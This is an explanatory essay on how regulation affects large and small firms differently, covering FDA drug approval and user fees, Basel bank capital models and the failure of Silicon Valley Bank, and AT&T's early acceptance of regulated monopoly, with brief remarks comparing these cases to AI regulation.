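The cost of drug regulation fell unevenly across companies. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, and they considered regulation a major cause of the rising expense and risk of research.

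*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) provides the most direct evidence. Thomas ranked American companies by research spending and compared research productivity across sizes. To separate the FDA's effect from a worldwide shortage of good ideas, he used the trend in Britain as a control. If American productivity fell by 60% while British productivity fell by 20%, for example, he would attribute only the difference to the FDA. Britain had a voluntary safety review from 1964 and no legal test of effectiveness until 1971, so it is a reasonable comparison, though not an unregulated one.

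Small American companies suffered what Thomas called "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest companies lost much less, and they apparently benefited overall because reduced competition increased their sales by more than they lost in research. Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. The comparison with Britain also answers part of the criticism of Peltzman, since a worldwide decline in discovery would have appeared there too. The study does not show that patients were worse off, because the drugs small firms lost may have been good ones or ones that would have failed the review, and measuring research output does not distinguish between them.

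The largest manufacturers lobbied against the 1962 law and then sued over it. Stigler advised that when a law's declared goals and its results differ, "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Anyone who applied this to Thomas's results would still conclude that these manufacturers had arranged the law for their own benefit.

### How a neutral regulator can favour familiar firms

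Large firms have also tended to get faster approval from the FDA. This might suggest capture, through close relations between those firms and the agency. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) examined whether the same pattern would appear if no company had any influence.

In the model, the regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe. It knows how well a new drug works but not how dangerous it is, and it learns about the danger gradually from trials. It cannot undo a mistake. It could withdraw a bad drug, but by then the public would have seen the error. Waiting also has a cost, because patients who want the drug put pressure on the agency and on the politicians who oversee it. At every moment the regulator therefore decides whether to approve now or keep studying, and its best rule is:

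*Approve when estimated danger < value of approving − value of waiting to learn more*

A drug that already looks worth approving may still have to wait, because one more month of data could reveal a problem. The value of waiting depends on how unsure the regulator still is. If *V* is its uncertainty at the start of the review, *t* the time spent reviewing and *σ²* the noise in the trial data, then (measuring uncertainty as a variance):

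*Remaining uncertainty = 1 ÷ (1/V + t/σ²)*

The firm's history affects *V*. A drug's danger depends partly on the drug itself and partly on how carefully its maker works. A regulator that has seen many products from one company has a good idea of how carefully that company works, but it has to guess when the company is new.

Suppose the drug and the firm each contribute 1 unit of uncertainty, and the noise is also 1 when time is measured in years. A drug from a firm with no past products then starts at *V* = 2. In the model, four previous approvals cut the firm's contribution to 1/5, so a familiar firm's drug starts at 1.2. Uncertainty falls to 0.5 after 14 months of review for the familiar firm's drug and 18 months for the newcomer's, even if the firms are equally careful and their drugs are identical. The regulator's full rule also accounts for how dangerous each drug looks, but the familiar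 firm keeps its advantage.

A familiar firm may keep its advantage over an unknown one even if its safety record is worse than average. Carpenter proves that the familiar firm can still win approval sooner, provided that its reputation is only somewhat bad and the drug is one the agency would approve fairly early. The regulator can allow for a weakness it knows about, but it can't tell how safe an unknown firm will turn out to be.

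Patients create a second advantage, because in the model they lobby for a drug only while they have no treatment. If a disease has 100,000 sufferers and the first drug cures half of them, the agency gains the gratitude of 50,000 people by approving it. A better drug that comes second and cures 80% can help only 40,000 of the 50,000 who remain, so there is less political pressure to approve it. This example leaves out the agency's expectations about drugs still in development, which somewhat reduce the pressure for the first one. Big companies are often the first to offer a drug for a new disease, as Burroughs Wellcome was with the AIDS drug AZT, so they get this advantage more often. When reviews are slow for everyone, a large company can also rely on income from its other products while a start-up runs out of money.

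All of this can happen at a diligent, honest and well-staffed agency if it learns from evidence and worries about being blamed.

Large firms' gains under an agency are strong evidence that it is captured only if uncaptured agencies rarely produce such gains. Suppose large firms do better under 90% of captured agencies and 80% of uncaptured ones, for the reasons in the model. A critic who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency is captured, then learns that large firms do better under it, should raise that estimate only to 53%.

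Carpenter suggests other evidence that could separate the explanations. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink, perhaps to nothing, once a researcher accounts for how many applications each company has made before, whereas it should remain if capture is the cause. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised if familiarity explains it, and on how well producers are organised if capture does. Earlier research on drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 found that companies with more employees, more research and more applications got faster decisions, but these traits go together, so the finding fits both explanations.

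The model assumes that companies submit drugs at a steady rate however strict the agency is, whereas real companies abandon projects when standards rise. It also assumes that the agency never loses knowledge, though real officials take theirs with them when they leave. The most important limit is that the model leaves out who wrote the law. An industry could capture Congress while the agency's reviewers stay honest. Carpenter also includes a firm's political influence in one version of the model, where it increases the advantage of being first. The model therefore doesn't show that the FDA or anyone else is free of capture.

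### Paying the regulator

By the early 1990s, drug companies, doctors and patient groups were complaining that the FDA was too slow. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, with the industry's support. Companies would pay for more reviewers, and the FDA would commit to deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a 2008 summary, gives the goals as a decision on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six for drugs the agency considers a priority. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

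The industry was paying for faster reviews, which many patients also wanted. Small companies may even have gained more than large ones, because a deadline limits how long a review can last, and open-ended reviews are hardest on the kind of start-up Carpenter describes, one unfamiliar to the regulator.

According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, companies will pay $4,600,753 for each application with clinical data in the 2027 fiscal year, and $416,857 a year for each approved product. The annual fee is a fixed compliance cost, so it takes 21% of revenue from a drug with $2 million in sales and 0.04% from one with $1 billion. However, the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that a small business pays nothing for its first application, and that drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. Counting two half-fee applications as one, companies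 paid nothing for 51 applications that year and paid fees for 68.

The same report shows that the agency has come to depend on the fees. They covered 77% of what it spent on reviewing drugs ($1.36 billion of $1.76 billion), up from about half in 2008.

A company owes the application fee when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and all the fees go into one pool. About 80% of the planned fee revenue comes from annual charges on products already approved. The FDA sets the charges each year to reach a total fixed by formula, so approving an extra drug divides that total among more products without increasing the budget. Congress also barred itself from replacing tax funding with the fees. The FDA may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviews. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Keeping payment separate from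 the result would also matter for AI evaluators, whose payment is an issue in Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026.

The industry has influence when the fees come up for renewal. They lapse every five years unless Congress extends them, and the current ones end on 30 September 2027. The FDA is already negotiating the terms for 2028 to 2032 with companies and other groups. BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies, argues that the fees do not change any safety standard or force the FDA to take short cuts. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* likewise describes talks about improving the review process, with no discussion of policy. Even if both are right, the talks can still affect safety. If a regulator learns about danger by taking time, an agreement on how long reviews take partly determines how much the regulator will know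 when it decides.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. One of them was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug review, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready. The deadline requires a decision, which the FDA can make by rejecting the drug. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

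Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five of the FDA's "black box" warnings, the most severe kind on a drug's label, and said the agency's records had missed some too. The corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that July, cover approvals from 1993 to 2005:

| | Number of drugs | Later withdrawn or given a black box warning |
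|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 5% |

The original figures had been 14% and 3%, so the gap remained, but it rests on only about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of them were in the wrong group, the rates would be closer to 10% and 7%. The definition of "near" matters for the same reason. Only 28% of the drugs in the study fell into that group, far from Throckmorton's vast majority, so the two sides must have been counting differently.

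The gap also does not prove that the deadline caused the problems. A drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause problems after approval. Comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after it would help test this, because the later ones should be at least as difficult to review. If the later ones turned out safer, haste would be the better explanation. The table does not allow this comparison because it groups early and late approvals together.

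In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) studied the question over a longer period and found that approvals clustered before deadlines. The drugs approved then again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers also matched each drug with similar ones, to reduce the chance that harder cases explained the difference. One possible cause, suggested by records from the FDA's advisory committees, is that hurried reviewers skimp on the last stage of the work, when they settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the usual doubts about observational data still apply.

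They also explain why an honest agency might accept this bargain. Anyone can see when the agency misses a deadline, and it would quickly and certainly lose funding. Harm from a rushed approval appears years later, and people may never trace it to the rush. Before 1992, the FDA was slow because it feared making visible mistakes, and the fees made lateness a visible mistake too.

On balance, the link between deadlines and later problems looks real, but its size is uncertain. A fair assessment of the fees would also have to weigh the benefit of getting good drugs about a year earlier, which the deadline studies do not measure.

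### Using a safety programme to keep out copies

The clearest abuse in this field came later, when brand-name companies discovered they could use a safety rule directly against their competitors. This abuse had little to do with how the FDA made decisions.

Some drugs are useful but so dangerous that the FDA allows them on the market only with special precautions. Thalidomide, the best-known case, returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer. It came with a programme that required doctors and pharmacies to register and patients to avoid pregnancy. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general powers to require such programmes, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies. These can restrict who may sell, prescribe or receive the riskiest drugs.

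A company that wants to sell a generic copy has to show that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate as the original, but it does not have to repeat the original trials. The comparison requires samples of the original, often thousands of pills, which the generic company normally buys from a wholesaler. If the drug is restricted, the wholesaler is not allowed to sell to the generic company, which has to ask the brand-name company, its future competitor. Several brand-name companies refused, saying that the safety programme did not allow the sale.

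Celgene, which sold thalidomide and its more profitable relative lenalidomide, was one of them. The generic manufacturer Mylan sued it under the antitrust laws in 2014, and they settled five years later. Other companies restricted distribution without any safety programme, by signing exclusive contracts with a few pharmacies.

The 2007 law barred companies from using the restrictions to block or delay a generic drug, but it gave generic makers no practical way to enforce the ban. The FDA could write to the brand-name company to confirm that a planned study had adequate safeguards and that supplying samples would not break the rules, but it could not order the company to sell them. Courts are generally reluctant to make a firm deal with its rivals, and antitrust cases took years, while the delay kept the brand-name price in place.

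The CREATES Act, passed in December 2019, gave generic makers a right to sue for samples. The generic maker must first ask to buy enough of the drug on ordinary commercial terms. If the drug is under a restrictive safety programme, the generic maker must also obtain the FDA's agreement that it will handle the drug safely. It can sue in federal court if the samples have not arrived 31 days after the brand-name company received the request and, where required, the FDA's agreement. A judge can order the sale, make the brand-name company pay the legal costs, and add a penalty of up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay. The penalty matters most, because without it a brand-name company could earn more by stalling than it would lose in court.

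The Act also made it easier for a generic maker to run its own safety programme, provided that the programme protects patients equally well. The 2007 law had normally required brand-name and generic makers to share one programme, which gave a brand-name company a second way to hold up its competitor, by never agreeing on the terms. The precautions against birth defects stayed in force throughout.

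## Bank capital rules and the banks' own risk models

The FDA relies on trials that drug companies run, but it judges the results itself. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank safety, gave large banks more freedom by letting them build their own statistical models of how risky their loans were. Once a supervisor had approved a model, its estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold to absorb losses.

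### What bank capital is for

That margin is the bank's capital, the funding from shareholders, which it never has to repay. If a bank lends €100, using €92 from depositors and other lenders and €8 from shareholders, it can lose up to €8 and still repay everyone it borrowed from. A €10 loss would leave it €2 short.

Banks left to themselves tend to hold too little capital. Governments insure deposits and often rescue failing banks, so a bank's lenders have little reason to ask how safe it is. Shareholders therefore keep the bank's profits, while taxpayers and other banks bear some of the losses. Tax law also favours debt over equity. A capital requirement makes shareholders risk more of their own money. It also benefits banks as a group, because a run on one can spread to others, but each bank would prefer the others to hold the extra capital.

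The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, set the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. A bank had to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, calculated by multiplying the value of each asset by a fixed percentage and adding up the results. Government bonds typically counted at 0% and loans to companies at 100%, so a €100 company loan needed €8 of capital. Banks had a reason to prefer lending to riskier companies, because these paid more interest but carried the same weight as safer ones.

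### Who asked for internal models

In 1998 the Committee announced a review. It said the new rules should at least maintain the amount of capital in the banking system and should improve competitive equality between banks.

The main lobbyist was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington group representing large American and European banks. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) describes its close ties to the regulators. A former chairman of the Committee had helped to found the IIF, and William McDonough, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003, was a friend of its managing director. The IIF was already asking for the use of internal models in November 1997, before the Committee had announced any review. Regulators were sceptical. Bank of England economists warned of "significant hurdles", and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems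 were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, discussed the idea in a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every member had come to support it, and the second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail.

Most small banks learned of the plan from that second draft. The vice-president of an association of American community banks said the modelling approach was by then "already set in stone". Midwest Bank, a regional lender, complained that 99% of American financial institutions could not qualify. The central banks of India and China also objected, without success.

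Small banks could not qualify because models are expensive to build and maintain. In Germany a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and had enough data on past defaults to test it. Many banks had more than 100 models, which they had to check every year. Because these compliance costs were largely fixed, they were worth paying only for a bank with a very large stock of loans. Other banks stayed on the standard method, which kept the old 100% weight for most company loans.

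Lall calls the result capture. Friendships and early access are circumstantial evidence, and the regulators had their own sound reason to want finer risk weights, because banks were exploiting the crude ones. But the charge is stronger than most because the Committee had published its aims beforehand. Its own trial calculations in 2006 then showed capital requirements falling by up to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced models and rising by 1.7% for banks on the standard method. The Committee went ahead with the rules, though it added a 6% margin to the formula to limit the fall in capital.

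### One loan under two methods

Under the simpler version of the model approach, the bank estimates one number for each borrower, the probability that it will default within a year. The regulators supply the rest of the formula. It asks how many such borrowers would default in an extremely bad year, of a kind that should occur about once in a thousand, and requires enough capital to cover the unexpected part of the loss:

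*Capital = share of loan lost in a default × (default rate in a very bad year − normal default rate) × adjustment for length of loan × 1.06*

The typical borrower in a German study of these models had an estimated default probability of 0.38%. The formula raises this to about 8.3% in the very bad year. Subtracting the normal rate leaves 7.95%. The formula assumes that a default costs 45% of an unsecured loan, so the unexpected loss is about 3.6% of the amount lent. The adjustment for a two-and-a-half-year loan multiplies this by 1.37, and the 6% margin brings the requirement to 5.19%.

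For an unsecured loan of €10 million, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Default probability used | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | None | 100% | €800,000 |
| Model, typical borrower | 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |
| Model, same borrower, if the estimate should have been higher | 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
| Model, safest quarter of borrowers, as banks reported them | 0.06% | 24% | €190,000 |
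| Model, safest quarter, at their actual default rate | 0.53% | 76% | €610,000 |

If the loan earns €80,000 a year, the shareholders of a bank on the standard method make 10% on their capital. At a bank with a model, they make 15% on the typical loan, ignoring the small extra interest on the borrowed money that replaces their capital. The bank with the model can therefore offer the customer a lower rate and still earn more. Some of this advantage is justified, since a safe loan does need less capital. But the formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small error in the estimate saves a bank the most on loans to them.

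### How accurate the models were

The German study, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), covers loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012, taken from the German central bank's register. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the model approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Their average assets were €133 billion, a hundred times those of the other banks.

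Supervisors approved models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans under models and others still under the standard method. Each bank estimated default probabilities for both kinds of loans, but only the estimates for loans under models affected its capital requirement. If the errors came only from imperfect models, they should have been similar for both kinds of loans.

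| Loans of the 45 banks, average for 2008–2012 | Still under the standard method | Under internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability the bank reported | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight from the model formula | 59% | 49% |
| Loss recorded at default, as a share of all lending | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate charged | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks underestimated defaults on loans whose capital requirements depended on their own models, and slightly overestimated defaults on their other loans. The recession explains part of the underestimate. In 2008 banks estimated that 1.5% of the loans under models would default, and 3.1% did, while in 2010 they estimated 2.0% and 2.3% defaulted. But the same recession also hit the other loans, where banks did not underestimate defaults.

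The two groups of borrowers might also have differed, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where one bank used a model for its loan and the other used the standard method. A default on one loan generally counts as a default on all, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default in the same year. The estimates for loans under models were 22% to 29% lower. Raising them by that much would increase the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

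The understatement was also largest where banks gained most from it: for the safest borrowers, at banks short of capital, and at banks that depended most on lending. By the paper's rough estimate, if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of that came from the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk.

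This may not have been fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a model came into force, a change that supervisors would have noticed. The problem was worst in loans made after the reform, perhaps because each bank won the customers whose risk its own model happened to underestimate. But banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew these loans were not safer. The interest rates come from a much smaller sample, though, and supervisors could not see them.

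### What the large banks gained

The 45 banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, and the market for company loans became more concentrated. The adopters were not a random sample and might have grown faster anyway, though lending by adopters and other banks had moved together before the reform. Within the 45 banks, groups of loans already under models grew about 8% more than groups still waiting for approval, a difference that is harder to explain by anything but the lower capital requirement.

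Among the 45, the bigger banks understated default probabilities less, and they may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements. The clear division was between banks that could afford models and the more than 1,500 that could not.

In Salop and Scheffman's account, a dominant firm profits from a rule that raises everyone's costs. Basel II had much the same effect on competition by lowering large banks' costs and leaving small banks' costs roughly unchanged. The large banks' shareholders gained, but the banks held less capital against loans that were at least as risky as before. Some borrowers also gained from cheaper or more plentiful credit, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the added risk. They say they have no evidence of regulatory capture. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, with only a few years of data on each, and could have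 missed the pattern in good faith.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, received approval to use its own risk models on 29 June 2007. Home loans had low estimated risk, so its capital requirement fell. In its half-year results that July, the bank said the benefits of Basel II allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%, as quoted in the blog post *northern rock interesting angle* (2007). On 14 September, after news that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency money, savers queued outside its branches in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

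The models did not cause the run, although the timing is embarrassing for the regulator. Northern Rock had not suffered large losses on its mortgages. It raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers, and in August 2007 those markets stopped lending. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* blamed the directors for this "reckless business model" and also criticised the regulator. The higher dividend did not drain the bank either, because the bank cancelled the payment after the run. But the approval did show what a bank may do when its supervisor accepts a model that rates it as safe. Northern Rock planned to give the freed capital to shareholders, although the formula did not account for the risk that its funding would disappear.

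American regulators moved more slowly, and no American commercial bank used these credit models to set its official capital requirement until 2014. The models therefore cannot explain much of the 2008 crisis in the United States.

### Barriers to entry after 2008

After the crisis, governments imposed stricter rules on capital, cash reserves and much else, and some bankers saw an advantage in them. Citigroup analysts who met Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, in early 2013 reported that he expected the new rules to make it harder for smaller firms to enter the market, widening the bank's "moat". Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, told investors in 2015 that regulation and technology had raised barriers to entry higher than at any time in modern history.

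These remarks were meant to reassure shareholders about costs, so they are weak evidence that either bank had wanted the rules. In 2011, Dimon had called the international capital standards anti-American. But a firm can fight a rule and then profit from it, as the largest drug manufacturers did after 1962.

The number of new banks fell from about 100 a year in the period starting in 1990 to about three a year in the period starting in 2010, according to McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Interest rates were also close to zero after the crisis, which narrows the gap between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays depositors. To separate the effect of low interest rates from that of regulation, Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated a model of decisions to open a bank, using American data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded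 that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

Regulation on its own might deter more than a quarter of new banks. Suppose 100 would open in a normal year. Low profits alone might cut that to 25, and new rules alone might cut it to 40. If the number fell to nearly zero when both were present, either one alone could account for most of the fall, and a researcher who saw only years with both could not easily measure the effect of the rules. Adams and Gramlich accordingly say that the separate effect of regulation is harder to quantify. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, but far fewer than 100 new banks opened in 2023 or 2024, which casts some doubt on low rates as the whole explanation.

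The study also tests Blankfein's claim only indirectly. Most new American banks are small local lenders, which do not compete with Goldman Sachs in advising on mergers or trading derivatives. The number of new bank charters therefore can't show whether regulation protected Goldman from mid-sized firms that might have become rivals.

### A surcharge that rises with size

One rule introduced after the crisis works against the largest banks. Since 2016, a bank whose failure could damage the whole financial system has had to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's method bases this surcharge on a score that gives equal weight to the bank's size, its connections with other financial firms, its complexity, its business across borders and how hard its services would be to replace. The surcharge rises with the score in steps, from 1% of risk-weighted assets to 3.5%.

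American banks must also calculate a second score, which replaces the last of these five factors with reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets, the weakness that brought down Northern Rock. The higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. JPMorgan's surcharge reached 4.5% in 2024. For a bank with $1.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that means $81 billion of shareholders' money, while a regional bank with $100 billion would normally face no surcharge. A fixed compliance cost would instead be a heavier burden on the regional bank, relative to its size.

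The surcharge can improve safety by making a large bank less likely to fail and by giving it a reason to become smaller or simpler. It also partly offsets an unfair advantage, since lenders charge a bank less if they expect the government to rescue it. But much of the score depends on figures for the last day of the year, so a bank can reduce its surcharge by shrinking some of its business each December.

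The largest American banks have tried to reduce the surcharge, complaining that it is higher under the American method than under the Basel one. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap was the widest on record by December 2026, and that six banks had higher surcharges under the American method. The Federal Reserve has proposed changes that could narrow the gap.

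Those changes have divided the banks. The American method currently divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a large lender borrows $400 billion against $1.6 trillion of such assets, a ratio of 25%, and a trading firm borrows $250 billion against $500 billion, a ratio of 50%. The trading firm looks twice as dependent on short-term borrowing, but the lender would look worse if the score depended only on the amount borrowed. The Fed proposed to take risk-weighted assets out of the calculation. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported this and that JPMorgan and Bank of America objected. Incumbents do not always share the same interests, and a regulator can learn from their criticisms of each other.

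### The fight over the final Basel III rules

Basel III, the international response to the crisis, kept internal models but limited them. Large banks had already won concessions between 2009 and 2011, according to Lall's *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global Financial Governance*. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed the final part, which set a minimum of 0.05% for banks' estimates of a company's default probability. This minimum would have had little effect in Germany, where banks had reported an average of 0.06% for their safest borrowers.

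A second, more useful limit prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets under models from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If this limit applied to the €10 million loan alone, a bank that reported a very low risk would need at least €580,000 of capital instead of €190,000. Because the limit applies to the bank as a whole, individual estimates can still be too low. The limit also reduces large banks' advantage over small ones.

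In July 2023 American regulators proposed a stricter version that would have ended the use of internal models for credit risk and raised the main capital requirement for large banks by an estimated 16%. The banks ran television advertisements against it, warned that mortgages and small business loans would cost more, and threatened to sue. In September 2024 the Fed offered to cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%, but the regulators never finalised that version either.

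A new proposal followed in 2026, and the industry liked it much more. Wiener (2026) argued in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* that it would improve banks' returns on home loans. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no date for compliance. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its annual stress test to make the resulting capital requirements less volatile. By 1 December it was preparing to finalise both Basel III and the new surcharge, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

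The banks' objections were not all self-serving, since a capital requirement that is too high can push lending to funds and other firms that bank supervisors don't oversee. Still, large banks lobbied for the models that lowered their requirements and against limits on those models. They accepted expensive paperwork far more readily than a higher capital ratio.

### The exemption for mid-sized banks

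Exempting smaller firms from a rule can leave out dangerous ones. After the crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision, including regular stress tests. Mid-sized banks complained that the rules treated them like JPMorgan. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of one such bank, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress to raise the threshold and said that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply some of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed relaxed many of the rules in 2019.

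SVB then grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion in two years, as technology start-ups deposited their investors' money. It put much of this into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They took out $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank of New York to stop the panic from spreading. Officials treated SVB's failure as a threat to the whole system, even though Congress had considered the bank too small to need the strictest rules.

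Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also wrote that Fed supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and had acted too slowly on those they found. SVB had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr concluded that the looser rules and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive had made matters worse. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been 9% short of that amount in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

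Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening as Barr's predecessor, said nothing in the review showed that the changes contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now its vice chair for supervision, argued that supervisors already had the powers they needed. She also objected that one official had written the review without the rest of the board, and called for an independent review.

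Several facts support the critics. The Fed's 2022 stress tests modeled a crisis in which interest rates fell, so they would probably have missed SVB's main problem. About $15 billion of its losses were on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted those losses against capital. No normal cash reserve could have covered the withdrawals that March. But a bank that failed a liquidity test in December would have had to start fixing the problem three months before the run. The exemption probably did not cause SVB's failure, but it removed one of the better chances to catch the problem.

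The threshold also took effect slowly. The Fed measured a bank's size as an average over four quarters and then gave the bank time to adapt, so SVB, which passed $100 billion in 2021, would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024. Thresholds in AI laws could have the same weakness, because an AI developer can grow faster than a bank.

The Fed is considering whether to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope the Fed will tie the thresholds to economic growth. If the economy grew by 5% a year in cash terms, a $100 billion threshold would rise to about $128 billion after five years. This would stop ordinary growth and inflation from bringing banks under rules that Congress did not intend for them. It would not address a bank that triples in size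 in two years. A threshold based on uninsured deposits or on the speed of growth would have covered SVB much sooner.

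## AT&T, regulated monopoly and the claim that outside equipment harmed the network

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, decided whether other companies' equipment was safe to connect to its lines. This was a stronger power than the one Basel II gave large banks, to grade their own loans. AT&T almost always refused to connect outside equipment, on the grounds that it could injure AT&T's workers and spoil other people's calls. The danger was partly real, but the government later found a way to control it while letting competitors in.

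### How AT&T came to accept regulation

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents began to expire in 1893, and within ten years more than 3,000 competitors had entered the business. AT&T's market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, and its return on investment from 46% to 8%, according to Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*. Over the same years the number of telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million.

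Competition also inconvenienced customers. Rival exchanges in the same town usually did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach everybody needed two telephones. AT&T often kept independent companies off its long-distance lines. The independents asked state legislatures for help, and from 1904 states began to require connection and to review rates. AT&T fought these laws at first.

Theodore Vail changed course after becoming president of AT&T in 1907. He wrote in that year's annual report that the company had no serious objection to public control if the regulators were independent and just and let investors earn a fair return. He wanted one connected system under one company, with regulation in place of competition. This suited AT&T because a commission that guaranteed it a fair return would have little reason to let a second company undercut its rates. Regulation also made a government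 takeover less likely. Britain nationalised most of its telephones in 1912, and the US Post Office ran the American system for a year from August 1918. The vaccine makers of 1902 had also chosen regulation when they faced a similar threat.

Meanwhile AT&T was buying independent telephone companies, and in 1909 it bought about 30% of Western Union, the main telegraph company. The Justice Department sued. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, settled the case with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. Accounts differ on whether the promise to stop buying competitors was absolute. Pai describes a complete ban, while Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes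 one that applied only when the federal Interstate Commerce Commission objected.

In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson told his attorney general that AT&T's offer was "very gratifying". The independent telephone companies were also delighted and called it a gift from "Santa Claus Bell". In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), the financier George Perkins objected that separating the telephone and telegraph companies would break up a partnership that had given the public cheap overnight telegrams.

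The letter did not require AT&T to connect with a rival exchange for local calls, so neighbours on different systems still could not telephone each other. An independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance network had to use that network wherever possible, which made it very hard for anyone to build a second one. The letter also did not preserve competition in the 1,800 or so communities that had it. AT&T and the independents swapped territories until each had a monopoly in its own area.

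In 1921 Congress removed most of what remained of the restriction on mergers. The Willis-Graham Act exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from the antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission found them to be in the public interest. By a widely quoted count, the commission approved 271 of AT&T's 274 proposed purchases between 1921 and 1934. Lawmakers had come to see the telephone as a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

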